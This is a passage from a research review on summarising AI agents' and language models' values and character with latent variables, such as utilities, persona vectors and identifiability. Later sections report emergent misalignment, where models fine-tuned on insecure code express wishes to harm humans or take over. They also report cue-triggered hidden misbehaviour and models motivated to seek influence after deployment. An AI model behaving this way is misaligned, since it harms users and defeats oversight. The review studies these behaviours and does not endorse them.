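$$R = \frac{w \cdot w^*}{D}, \qquad Q = \frac{w \cdot w}{D}$$

$R$ measures how well the agent's weights align with the correct weights $w^*$, and $Q$ measures the size of the agent's weights. With the size of $w^*$ fixed at 1 on the same scale, the normalised overlap is $\rho = R/\sqrt{Q}$, and the chance of a wrong decision is $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$. An agent with $\rho = 0$ is guessing. At $\rho = 0.9$, it gets 14% of decisions wrong and completes about 16% of 12-decision episodes without a mistake.

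Two numbers suffice because the outcome of each decision depends on the observation only through $w \cdot x$ and $w^* \cdot x$, and $R$ and $Q$ determine how these vary together. The average effect of an update on $R$ and $Q$ therefore depends only on their current values. Random fluctuations around this average vanish as $D$ goes to infinity, which leaves two ordinary differential equations:

$$\frac{dR}{d\alpha} = \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{2\pi}}(1+\rho)P^{T-1}, \qquad \frac{dQ}{d\alpha} = \eta\sqrt{\frac{2Q}{\pi}}(1+\rho)P^{T-1} + \frac{\eta^2}{T}P^T$$

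Here $\alpha$ is the number of episodes divided by $D$, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $P$ is the chance of a correct decision. Simulations with $D = 900$ already match the equations closely.

When rewards are rare, the factor $P^{T-1}$ causes the agent to spend a long time on a plateau and then improve rapidly. With 12 decisions per episode, the factor is 1/2,048 for an agent that guesses and 0.31 for one that is right 90% of the time, over 600 times larger.

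Patel and colleagues also derive a trade-off between speed and accuracy. An agent that needs only some correct decisions to earn a reward gets rewarded sooner and learns faster at first. But those rewards also reinforce its mistakes, so it ends up less accurate than an agent that must get every decision right.

They tested this in a modified version of the video game Bossfight, where the agent must dodge projectiles until time runs out. Extra lives represent permitted mistakes. Agents trained with one life learned more slowly than agents trained with four, but eventually did better when both had only one life. Deeper networks showed a similar trade-off in Pong. These experiments support the qualitative prediction, but the equations apply only to the simple learner, whose actions don't affect what it observes next.

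Like latent policy gradients, this model predicts its latents from the training plan, but its equations are derived mathematically rather than fitted to agents' choices. It requires a known $w^*$, which nobody has for a real agent. $R$ and $Q$ also show only how often an agent errs. Two agents with the same values can err on different observations, and could behave very differently in situations unlike those in training. To study goal misgeneralisation, one could add a third list of weights for a proxy goal, use observations in which the proxy and the correct policy usually agree, and track the agent's overlap with each.

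## Latent variables for values and character in language models

Brown and Young could summarise a maze agent by testing it on 24 objects. Language models have no such fixed list of options, so researchers must first decide what to measure. Some ask a model many questions and fit latent variables to its answers, much as Brown and Young did with their agents' choices. Others read the latents from the model's activations, the numbers its network computes while it processes text.

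### Utilities fitted to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted preference scores, which they call utilities, to 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Each prompt gave a model two of these and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair several times in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

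The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so they asked only about the pairs that seemed most informative. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the value of an outcome $x$ varies from one occasion to the next. It follows a bell curve with mean $m_x$ and variance $s_x^2$. If $d = m_x - m_y$ is the gap between the means of two outcomes, then

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi(d/s), \qquad s^2 = s_x^2 + s_y^2$$

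Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which has almost the same S-shape as the logistic curve in Boltzmann-rational choice. The main difference is that each outcome has its own variance, so a language model can be consistent about some outcomes and erratic about others. This takes two numbers per outcome, or 1,000 per language model. The fitted scores don't use features that outcomes share, such as a parrot and a cat both being pets, so they can't predict choices about an outcome that isn't on the list.

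The fitted utility scores described the larger models well. Mazeika and colleagues found circular preferences in less than 1% of sets of three outcomes in the largest models, whereas random answers would produce them 25% of the time. The scores also predicted choices more accurately as models got larger. A linear probe, a weighted sum of a model's activations, could estimate an outcome's score from its text. In larger models the probe was nearly as accurate as the fitted scores, and unlike them it can be applied to new outcomes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

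The best-known results concern exchange rates. For each good $X$, such as lives saved in one country, they fitted a curve to the utility of $N$ units:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

They compared the curves and calculated that GPT-4o would give up roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life. A small difference in utility can produce a ratio this large because the curves are logarithmic. If both countries have the same $a$, a tenfold exchange rate means a utility gap of $2.3a$. With made-up values of $a = 0.1$ and variances of 1, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 56% of the time. Measuring the strength of the preference would require the choice rates.

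### Criticism of the fitted utilities

If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested 16 model configurations for this. They wrote a "ladder" of seven versions, from least to most attractive, for each of 100 of the outcomes. The models compared every version with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. A model passes on a given ladder and statement if it picks each version over the statement at least as often as it picks any worse version.

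The models passed 59.5% of the time on average. They clearly recognised the order of the versions, because they chose the better one about 97% of the time when they compared two versions from the same ladder directly. Coherence also didn't rise steadily with scale. These are the pass rates for the three sizes of GPT-5.4:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
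| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The pass rate is a questionable measure of coherence, though, because a model whose choices don't depend on the ladder also passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, at 80.1%, but the smallest share of cases with a statistically clear upward trend. An untuned version of GLM-4.5 had the lowest pass rate, at 10.1%, and one of the largest shares with a clear trend. Its choices came from log-probabilities instead of sampled answers, so tiny dips that would not show up in other models probably counted as failures.

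Ajavi and colleagues also found that an outcome's position on its ladder helps to predict held-out choices. The average AUC was 0.918, compared with 0.664 when they shuffled the positions. (AUC is the chance that a prediction ranks a random "yes" above a random "no", so random guessing scores 0.5.) Utilities therefore seem to give a good rough ordering of outcomes, but they are less reliable for outcomes that are close together.

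Forced choices can also create preferences that a model wouldn't otherwise express. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models for their stated preferences and let them answer that they had no preference or that it depends. Models gave one of these answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. Swapping the order of the options shows whether a model always answers "A", but not whether it consistently leans towards one option when it would rather not choose. The maze experiments have less of this problem because an agent can end an episode without reaching either object.

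A harder question is whether the utilities affect anything except answers to questions about preferences. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models and predicted held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy. They then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations. The prompts promised that if the work was judged the best, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was either one that the model had ranked highly or one it had ranked low. Judges who couldn't see the prompts compared the results:

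| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome vs. low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong request for effort vs. ordinary prompt | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer vs. "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome vs. no outcome | 40.5% |

The models could write better when told to, and the judges could tell the difference, so an insensitive test doesn't fully explain the near-50% result for utilities. The harmful outcomes did lower the quality of the work, but Zhou and Ackerman picked outcomes that developers had probably trained models to oppose, so this effect may come from safety training rather than from each model's own ranking. The utilities summarize these models' choices between descriptions well, but they are a poor predictor of how hard the models work.

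A model with fewer latents could be easier to interpret. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* borrows a model of polite speech from cognitive science, in which a speaker weighs competing aims such as being accurate and being kind. Each weight has a defined meaning before the model is fitted. The weights shifted predictably when language models were prompted to prioritise certain goals, and the paper also applies the method to open models during reinforcement learning. However, the weights cover only the trade-offs that researchers built into the cognitive model.

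### Predicting decisions from one latent belief

If a model estimates that a patient has a 25% chance of kidney disease, it should recommend a test when the instructions set the threshold for testing at 20%, but not when they set it at 33%. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could explain many such answers about the same case.

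They used 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for chronic kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they collected three probability judgments and 13 decisions. Some decisions came with an explicit threshold, which they expressed as a probability, as the relative cost of two kinds of mistake, or as a bet. If $z$ is the latent belief and $\tau$ is the threshold, the chance that the model acts is given by

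$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{act}) = \alpha + \beta\,\big[\operatorname{logit}(z) - \operatorname{logit}(\tau)\big]$$

where $\operatorname{logit}$ converts a probability to log-odds. The number $\beta$ is how sharply the model responds to the threshold, and $\alpha$ is any general tendency to act. For example, with $\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 4$ and a belief of 25%, the model recommends the test 76% of the time at the 20% threshold and 16% of the time at the 33% threshold.

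Smolin and Wilder inferred $z$ from a model's probability judgments and used it to predict its decisions, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Adding a second dimension to the belief did not detectably improve the predictions.

They also fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in two domains and tested them in the third. For the most capable models, AUC was close to 1 and the predictions still explained about 60% to 80% of the variation. Predictions for weaker models got much worse. Those models often applied a different threshold when the same decision was framed as a bet, an effect that was largely absent in the strongest model.

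This is good evidence that a summary can partly carry over to a new domain. Only the rule that turns a belief into a decision carries over, so the observer still needs some of the model's answers about each new case to infer $z$. A belief measured in one conversation may also be wrong for the next. In two models, about half the variation in probability judgments about the same case came from differences in the reasoning the model wrote before giving its judgment.

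### How persona vectors work

Researchers with access to a model's network can look for a trait directly in its activations. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors for this purpose in 2025. Lambert explains that the method can start from only a written description of a trait.

To build a vector for sycophancy, for instance, researchers write prompts that tell the model to be sycophantic and others that tell it not to be. A second model scores the answers, and the researchers keep those that clearly show or avoid the trait. They average the activations over each set of answers and subtract:

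$$v = \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}$$

Here $\bar h^{+}$ is the average activation at one layer when the model shows the trait, and $\bar h^{-}$ is the average when it doesn't. The vector $v$ contains thousands of numbers, but the latent is a single number that measures how far the model's activations lie along $v$. Researchers can also steer the model by adding a multiple of $v$ to its activations while it generates text.

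To track fine-tuning, they run the same prompts through the model before and after training and measure how far the average activation has moved along the vector:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{(\bar h_{\text{after}} - \bar h_{\text{before}})\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

A positive shift along the sycophancy vector during training may mean that the model has become more sycophantic, even if nobody intended it. Runjin Chen's team found that such shifts correlated with changes in the trait. The method can also flag training data that would cause an unwanted shift. But it can only track traits that someone has already thought of and described.

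### When persona vectors appear in training

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) built persona vectors for four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour) at 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open language model. Models in pretraining have only learned to continue text and don't reliably follow instructions, so the prompts described a character called Alex and asked what Alex would do. The researchers then added each vector to the model's activations, had the model answer neutral prompts, and measured how much more strongly the trait appeared.

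Useful vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have formed earlier, because the method only works once the model can write coherent text. The effect of the evil vector levelled off by about 12 billion tokens (fragments of text), while the humour trait had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

Vectors from early checkpoints could also steer the fully post-trained model, although later vectors generally worked better. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, which is still far above chance because unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The content of the trait also changed somewhat. For example, sadism became more common in the evil answers during pretraining.

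The three stages of OLMo-3's post-training affected the traits differently. After supervised fine-tuning, the impoliteness vector had less effect, but the other three vectors had more. Evil and sycophancy fell at the next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO). Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then lowered them only slightly further. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that the drop comes at DPO because the preference data first discourages harmful content at that stage.

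These results measure how strongly a vector can steer the model, not how evil or sycophantic the model normally is. A model could become harder to steer towards evil while its ordinary behaviour stayed the same. Tracking the trait itself would require measuring where each checkpoint's activations lie along a fixed vector, as in the fine-tuning method. The steering effects can also be modest. In a comparison of ways to build the evil vector, the average evil score was 1.6 out of 100 without steering, and the best method raised it by 12.8 points.

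Moskvoretskii and colleagues found broadly similar results in a second model, Apertus-8B, whose earliest available checkpoint is 1.4% of the way through pretraining. Post-training generally weakened the vectors in Apertus-8B less than those in OLMo-3. The exception was evil, the trait that matters most for safety. Evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished model.

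Unsurprisingly, a model learns a direction for cruelty early in training, since online stories and arguments are full of cruelty and the model needs the concept to predict what a cruel character will say next. Having the concept doesn't mean that the model itself tends to be cruel.

### The value axis

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) used the same subtraction to find a direction for value in the reinforcement learning sense (how likely the current approach is to succeed), not moral values.

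One study generated 300 conversations in which a model has to guess a hidden rule for rewriting a paragraph, such as adding a dash. The study computed a value axis from the first paragraph the model wrote after discovering the rule, by subtracting the average activation before the dash from the average after it. In Qwen3-8B, activations lay further along this axis when the model said it was confident in an answer and when code was correct. Pushing activations towards the high-value end made the model less likely to stop and correct itself.

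Training can change this latent. After DPO taught models to choose a particular word, that word had the highest value among the options in 36% of trials, up from 21%. But raising the value of an option in the prompt didn't make the model choose it more often. The latent seems to measure confidence in what the model is already doing, so it can't replace a preference score.

### Tracking values through post-training

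*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) measured values more directly by asking models for their opinions at checkpoints throughout post-training. It used 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. The latent for a topic is the average probability of each of the three stances, so 33 numbers describe a checkpoint.

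Supervised fine-tuning changed the stances quickly. When Llama-3-3B trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, nearly all of it in the first 9% of the stage. On Alpaca, a dataset of synthetic instructions, the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15 instead. Neither dataset is meant to teach political opinions, but their examples leaned the same way as the shifts. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

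Bhatia and colleagues conclude that later preference training rarely changes the values set by fine-tuning, but their results vary by algorithm and topic. With a standard preference dataset, the SimPO algorithm raised support on immigration by 0.18 and on climate change by 0.27, both larger than the shift from fine-tuning on Alpaca. For other combinations, support hardly changed.

They think the effects are small because the preferred and rejected answers in standard preference data usually express the same values and differ mainly in style. To test this, they wrote pairs of answers that took opposite sides. When the supportive answer was always preferred, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15. PPO barely changed support, probably because it penalises the model for moving away from its starting point.

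The maze agents similarly kept their early values because nothing in the second stage discouraged them. A language model's stance on immigration can persist through preference training that never contrasts two stances on the issue. This could also reconcile the results with those from OLMo-3. Preference data often contrasts harmful answers with harmless ones, so it can weaken an evil persona while leaving political opinions mostly unchanged.

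### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can change a model's character broadly. In experiments by Jan Betley and colleagues, models fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to express desires to harm humans or take over the world. This effect, called emergent misalignment, is a natural test for low-dimensional summaries because many behaviours change together.

*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) reviews several attempts to describe the change. In one, which limited fine-tuning to rank-1 updates, models learned directions for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. In another, models misaligned under different training conditions had similar misalignment directions, which suggests that one latent variable could describe them all.

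Arnold and Lörch used order parameters, numbers that change sharply when a system passes from one state to another. They found that the model's behaviour changed well after the peak in the gradient norm, a measure of how strongly the training data is pushing on the weights. The peak could therefore serve as an early warning, but it doesn't indicate which trait is about to change. Tracking a few persona vectors at the same time might help identify the trait.

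### Can the training plan predict these latents?

Latent policy gradients was the first worked example of a research agenda called Developmental Cognitive Interpretability, which appeared in May 2026. The aim is to predict how an AI will behave in unfamiliar situations by modelling how its goals, beliefs and other such latents develop over training. It depends on four assumptions:

| Assumption | Maze agents | Language models |
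|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in unfamiliar situations has some structure | Supported | Supported, though behaviour can depend heavily on context |
| A few readable latents capture that structure | Mostly supported | Mixed |
| Training information alone predicts the latents | Supported for one or two stages | Little direct evidence |
| What researchers learn from some AIs carries over to new training pipelines and new situations | Supported for new pipelines | Some evidence for new situations, none for new pipelines |

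When the agenda appeared, nobody had directly tested the last two assumptions in language models, and its case for them was indirect. For example, scaling laws use the amount of training a model gets to estimate how well it will predict text. That is encouraging, but a model's average error on text is a much simpler thing to predict than its values.

Later results mostly concern the second assumption and are mixed. Smolin and Wilder found that one latent belief predicts many decisions, including some in a new domain. Zhou and Ackerman found that utilities don't predict effort. Neither study tries to predict a latent from the training plan.

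The earlier work by Bhatia and colleagues comes closest to such a prediction, because the stances in a fine-tuning dataset matched the direction in which the model moved. It covered only two datasets and is far from a fitted model of training, but its method would be a good starting point for one. Researchers could fine-tune small models on many mixtures of datasets, in different orders, and fit a model of how the stances change. They could then test its predictions on held-out mixtures, much as Brown and Young did with held-out pipelines.

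### Why would the latents move?

Even a good prediction would leave open why training on one behaviour changes another. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. One can write this idea as Bayes' rule. If the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ in training, then

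$$\frac{P(\text{malicious} \mid x, y)}{P(\text{benign} \mid x, y)} = \frac{P(y \mid x, \text{malicious})}{P(y \mid x, \text{benign})} \times \frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{benign})}$$

Suppose a malicious programmer would slip a security flaw into code half the time and a benign one would do so 1% of the time. One example of insecure code then multiplies the odds that the Assistant is malicious by 50. If the user had asked for insecure code, both programmers would write it, and the example would be no evidence of malice. Consistent with this, the model doesn't become broadly misaligned when researchers change the training prompts to request insecure code explicitly, a technique called inoculation prompting.

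In the behavioural selection model, which starts from reward instead of characters, a motivation gains influence during training if it leads to actions that training reinforces. Many motivations can do this equally well. A model might do a task because it cares about the result, because it wants the reward, or because it wants to be deployed and gain influence later. Reward alone doesn't determine which of these a model learns, so the theory also has to specify which motivations are easier to learn. Latent policy gradients is a simple model of this kind, and its saliency matrix describes what is easy to learn.

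Both the persona model and a selection model could explain inoculation prompting, although it may seem to favour the persona model because the rewarded code is the same with or without a request for insecure code. Under a selection model, inoculation prompting could be a form of blocking. When the user asks for insecure code, the language model's existing tendency to follow instructions already produces it, so training does little to strengthen a malicious motivation. Without the request, following instructions doesn't produce the insecure code, so training can strengthen another motivation.

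The two accounts make more clearly different predictions about long reinforcement learning. If post-training only selects among characters from pretraining, the model should keep behaving like some recognisable character. If selection for reward dominates, enough training could produce motivations unlike those of any character in the data. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant accounts for all of a model's goal-directed behaviour. The early persona vectors in OLMo-3 fit their view that post-training reuses what pretraining built, but don't rule out selection for reward, which could act on the same directions.

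The persona model also suggests that a saliency matrix for character traits might come from pretraining. If traits that go together in human writing also rise together in training, their similarities should already be present in the pretrained model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the evil and impolite vectors developed in parallel, which hints at this. To test it, researchers could measure the similarity between many persona vectors before post-training, fine-tune copies of the model, each on a single trait, and check whether the similarities predict which other traits increase.

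## When a summary fits the behaviour but misdescribes the agent

Two agents with different goals can make the same choices in every observed situation. A summary fitted to those choices can then describe the wrong goal, even if all its predictions so far have been right. Statisticians call a latent variable identifiable if only one value of it is consistent with the data. Many latents that researchers fit to agents are not identifiable, which matters for some uses but not others.

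### Two goals that produce the same choices

Suppose an agent can press a lever or do nothing. Pressing gives a coin half the time and an electric shock half the time. An agent that loves coins and hates shocks might score them at 10 and −4, while an agent that mildly likes both might score them at 2 and 4. Both score doing nothing at 0. A press is worth 3 on average to either agent, so if both are Boltzmann-rational, both press 95% of the time. Watching them for longer wouldn't help anyone tell them apart, but changing the lever would:

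| What the lever gives | Agent that hates shocks presses | Agent that likes shocks presses |
|---|---|---|
| Coin 50%, shock 50% | 95% | 95% |
| Coin 40%, shock 60% | 83% | 96% |
| Always a shock | 2% | 98% |

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much of an agent's reward function stays hidden even from an observer with unlimited data. If the agent is Boltzmann-rational and the environment is fixed, two kinds of change to the rewards leave its policy the same. One moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average, as in the lever example. The other is potential shaping:

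$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the situations before and after action $a$, the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and $\Phi$ assigns each situation an arbitrary number. The agent gains the extra reward on entering a situation and loses it on leaving, so the extra amounts cancel except for a constant that depends on where the agent started. A maze agent that gains reward for each step towards a cross and loses it for each step away can therefore have the same policy as one rewarded only on arrival.

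Mistakes can make an agent's rewards easier to infer. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons between possible stretches of behaviour reveal more than error-free comparisons, because the error rate indicates how far apart two options are, while error-free choices reveal only which is better. This holds only if the noise has exactly the form the observer assumes.

Skalse and colleagues also treat the ambiguity as harmless for a given purpose if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same answer. Someone who only wants a good policy for the same environment can usually ignore it. But if a new environment changes what an action leads to, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly can give that action any value. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action, as they do with the lever. Data from several environments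 can reduce the ambiguity, and even the small change from 50% to 60% shocks begins to separate the two agents.

### When the agent may be irrational

All of this assumes that the observer knows how the agent turns its goals into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, which is whatever rule turns the reward into a policy. Any reward function then fits any policy, because some planner connects the two. Here are three descriptions of a maze agent that always goes to crosses:

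| What the agent wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| Crosses | It does what it wants |
| To avoid crosses | It does the opposite of what it wants |
| Nothing | It goes to crosses regardless |

These descriptions make the same predictions in every maze, so testing the agent in more mazes can't separate them.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the usual remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't help when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that produces a description. Reversing both the reward and the planner barely lengthens the program. The description in which the agent wants nothing is among the shortest, since it requires little more than the policy itself. They also argue, less formally, that a sensible account of a person's wants and biases has to be longer, because it must specify which of the person's actions were mistakes. They conclude that an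 observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as rational, which can't come from behaviour alone.

Brown and Young make an assumption of this kind when they use the Boltzmann rule. Under this assumption, a preference score describes the agent's choices by definition. For trained agents, we also have evidence that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer lacks. We can look inside the network. We also know that PPO strengthened the actions that led to crosses, so it is strained to say that the agent wants to avoid them.

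### What the choices leave open in the maze model

The ten latents in latent policy gradients have an ambiguity of their own, because one can rotate them and adjust $S$ to match. If $Q$ is a rotation, $QQ^T$ is the identity matrix, so

$$\phi\cdot S w = \phi\cdot (SQ)(Q^T w)$$

Training doesn't expose the difference, because the direction of each update, $S^T\phi$, rotates in the same way.

Suppose a model has two latents, the value of red, which is 1, and the value of cross, which is 2. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives latents of 2.12 and 0.71. Increasing the first raises the values of red and cross equally, while increasing the second raises the value of cross and lowers that of red. We might call the original latents a taste for red and a taste for crosses, and the rotated ones a general appetite and a leaning towards shape. Both pairs give red a value of 1 and cross a value of 2, so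 we can't determine from the agent's choices which names are right.

Requiring $S$ to be triangular selects, by convention, one of the rotated versions. This lets people who fit the same data compare their numbers, but it does not make the selected latents more real than the others. The sign of the starting value is also a convention. Brown and Young read $w_0 = -0.372$ as a slight tendency not to pursue goals, but reversing the sign of $w_0$ and of every entry in $S$ would change no prediction. The objects' negative starting values are better evidence for their reading.

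The feature values, $Sw$, don't change under rotation, but the agents' choices don't fully determine them either. Every object has exactly one colour and one shape, so we can add any number to all the colours and subtract it from all the shapes. Here are the values from the worked example of an agent trained only on red crosses, before and after a shift of 0.5:

| | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
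|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Shifted | 0.97 | 0.43 | 0.47 | −0.55 |

In the original version, cross is worth about twice as much as red, and in the shifted version red is worth about twice as much as cross. Yet a blue cross is worth 0.90 and a red diamond 0.42 in both, so the agent's choices would be the same. Those choices are enough to determine how much more the agent values red than blue, or crosses than diamonds. They also determine the average score of all red objects, because that average includes every shape. Brown and Young's finding that this agent prefers crosses to red things still holds because it uses such averages.

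The similarity table $SS^T$ has the same problem. If the latents may start at different values, we can add 1 to every entry that pairs two colours or two shapes, and subtract 1 from every entry that pairs a colour with a shape. The similarity of two objects is the sum of two entries from each group, so the changes cancel. But the entry for cross and diamond goes from −0.792 to 0.208. We therefore can't conclude from the table alone that training on crosses lowers the value of diamonds.

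Requiring all the latents to start at the same value is a convenient choice that happens to rule out most of these alternatives. Some freedom remains even then, because the model has 57 fitted numbers but its predictions depend on at most 55. The 24 objects' feature lists span only nine dimensions, which leaves at most 45 numbers for the objects' similarities, nine for their starting values, and $\tau$. Testing agents on an object with two colours and one shape would help to settle the split between colour and shape, provided that feature values still add up for such an object.

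### Is there a value inside the network?

A fitted score doesn't have to correspond to anything in the network. An agent that goes to crosses 80% of the time might have a part that represents how good crosses are, or it might have hundreds of separate habits that together produce this behaviour.

In 2023, Mini and colleagues found something close to a goal inside a maze-solving network with 3.5 million parameters. Langosco and colleagues had trained it to reach a piece of cheese that was always near the top-right corner. About halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels (grids of activations that roughly match the layout of the maze) were active where the cheese was. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in these channels with those from other mazes. At the point where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, this changed its most likely move in 40% of cases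 when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

Changing one of the 32,768 activations at that layer could also redirect the agent, which then often headed for the corresponding place in the maze. But the control was partial, since moving the real cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it. The channels also represent where the cheese is, not how strongly the agent prefers it. A preference score would depend on how strongly the rest of the network responds to the channels, and that response is harder to locate.

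A later experiment had less success with a different agent, a transformer with about 5 million parameters that played Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. Linear probes on its activations accurately predicted the goals it might be pursuing, but so did probes that used only the agent's input, because the best next move is often obvious from the state of the game. Editing the activations along the probes' directions didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

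The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the agent on other rewards, such as one for killing cows. When they copied a small part of the changed weights (between 500 and 50,000) into the original agent, it did as well on the new reward as the fine-tuned copy. The researchers suggest that the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals rather than a general planner that could pursue any goal. But copying weights from a fine-tuned agent partly repeats the fine-tuning, so this is weak evidence about the original agent's goals.

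Newer work on a language model falls between these two results. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on navigating grids written out as text. A small neural network trained on the model's activations identified what was in each square about 70% of the time. It placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, even in the largest grids.

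The decoded maps seem to explain some of the model's errors. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% on average would have been right on the decoded map. This percentage should be compared with a chance baseline, because two of the four directions are often equally good in an open grid, and a wrong move will sometimes be right even on an inaccurate map. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than they fitted the decoded map.

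Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the model's behaviour by editing its activations. In these preliminary tests, edits changed the model's moves only when they covered all layers and were made either at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Editing a single layer at the positions where they had decoded the map had no effect. A network does not necessarily use information at the point where a probe can find it.

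*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) makes a similar point about models that infer an agent's beliefs and desires by observing it. Correctly identifying the agent's goal does not show that the model represents desires separately from everything else. The paper tests for this by editing the inferred desire and comparing the goal the model then predicts with the goal a simulated agent pursues when put in the same edited state.

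A similar test would be possible with Brown and Young's agents. Someone could look in the network's last shared layer, which has 512 units, for a direction that correlates with a preference for crosses, shift the activations along it, and check whether the agent's choices among all 24 objects change as the fitted values predict.

### Behaviour that depends on the context

An average can also misdescribe an agent that behaves differently in different situations. The cheese-seeking network reached the cheese in 71% of the mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Mini and colleagues used three distances in the maze to predict its choice correctly 82% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it, as if seeing the cheese nearby made the network pursue it.

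In a language model, the hidden context may be the one that matters most for safety. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that a cue can still trigger emergent misalignment after mixing in harmless data seems to have removed it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard test questions were misaligned. This rose to 25% when they told the model to format its answers as Python strings, a format that resembles the coding examples. With only 20% insecure code, 22% of answers were still misaligned under the same instruction.

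Suppose one conversation in 100 contains such a cue. A model that misbehaves in a quarter of those conversations and in no others has an average rate of 0.25%, the same as a model that misbehaves in one of every 400 conversations of any kind. But anyone who uses the first model for coding will have a much worse experience. Measuring a persona vector only on ordinary prompts could also fail to reveal this difference.

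The totals also hid differences between questions. With the coding cue, the overall rate rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but on some questions the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with six random seeds at three of the mixtures and found that the pattern wasn't noise. A single latent for how misaligned the model is could not produce this pattern if every answer gets worse as the latent rises.

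Training prompts that openly ask for insecure code were found to prevent emergent misalignment, but misaligned answers can still appear when test questions resemble those prompts. When the test questions had a similar educational framing, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time and GPT-4o 0.3% of the time, so the effect depends on the model.

Misbehaviour may stay hidden in this way even without harmless training data. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* reports that, in three families of models trained only on harmful examples, triggers alone can confine misbehaviour to prompts that include them.

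The obvious fix is to fit separate latents for each context, but this requires knowing which contexts to try. Dubiński and colleagues could guess that fish would be a cue for a model trained on poisonous fish recipes because they knew what was in the training data. Latent policy gradients also starts from the training plan, which helps researchers choose cues to test in a way that examining only the finished model does not.

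### Would a thousand dimensions be enough?

If a few numbers can't describe a language model's character, perhaps a larger but still manageable set can. A 2026 research proposal suggests looking for about a thousand dimensions that describe how different aspects of a model's behaviour change together. That number is a hope and hasn't been measured, but it falls between two extremes that wouldn't work. A single dimension of good and evil would be very convenient but is surely too simple, and nobody could specify the trillion or so weights of a large model one by one.

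The argument for such a structure resembles the persona selection model, according to which a language model that learns to predict human writing also learns which behaviours go together in it. If developers understood these links, they would need fewer training examples and could put more care into each.

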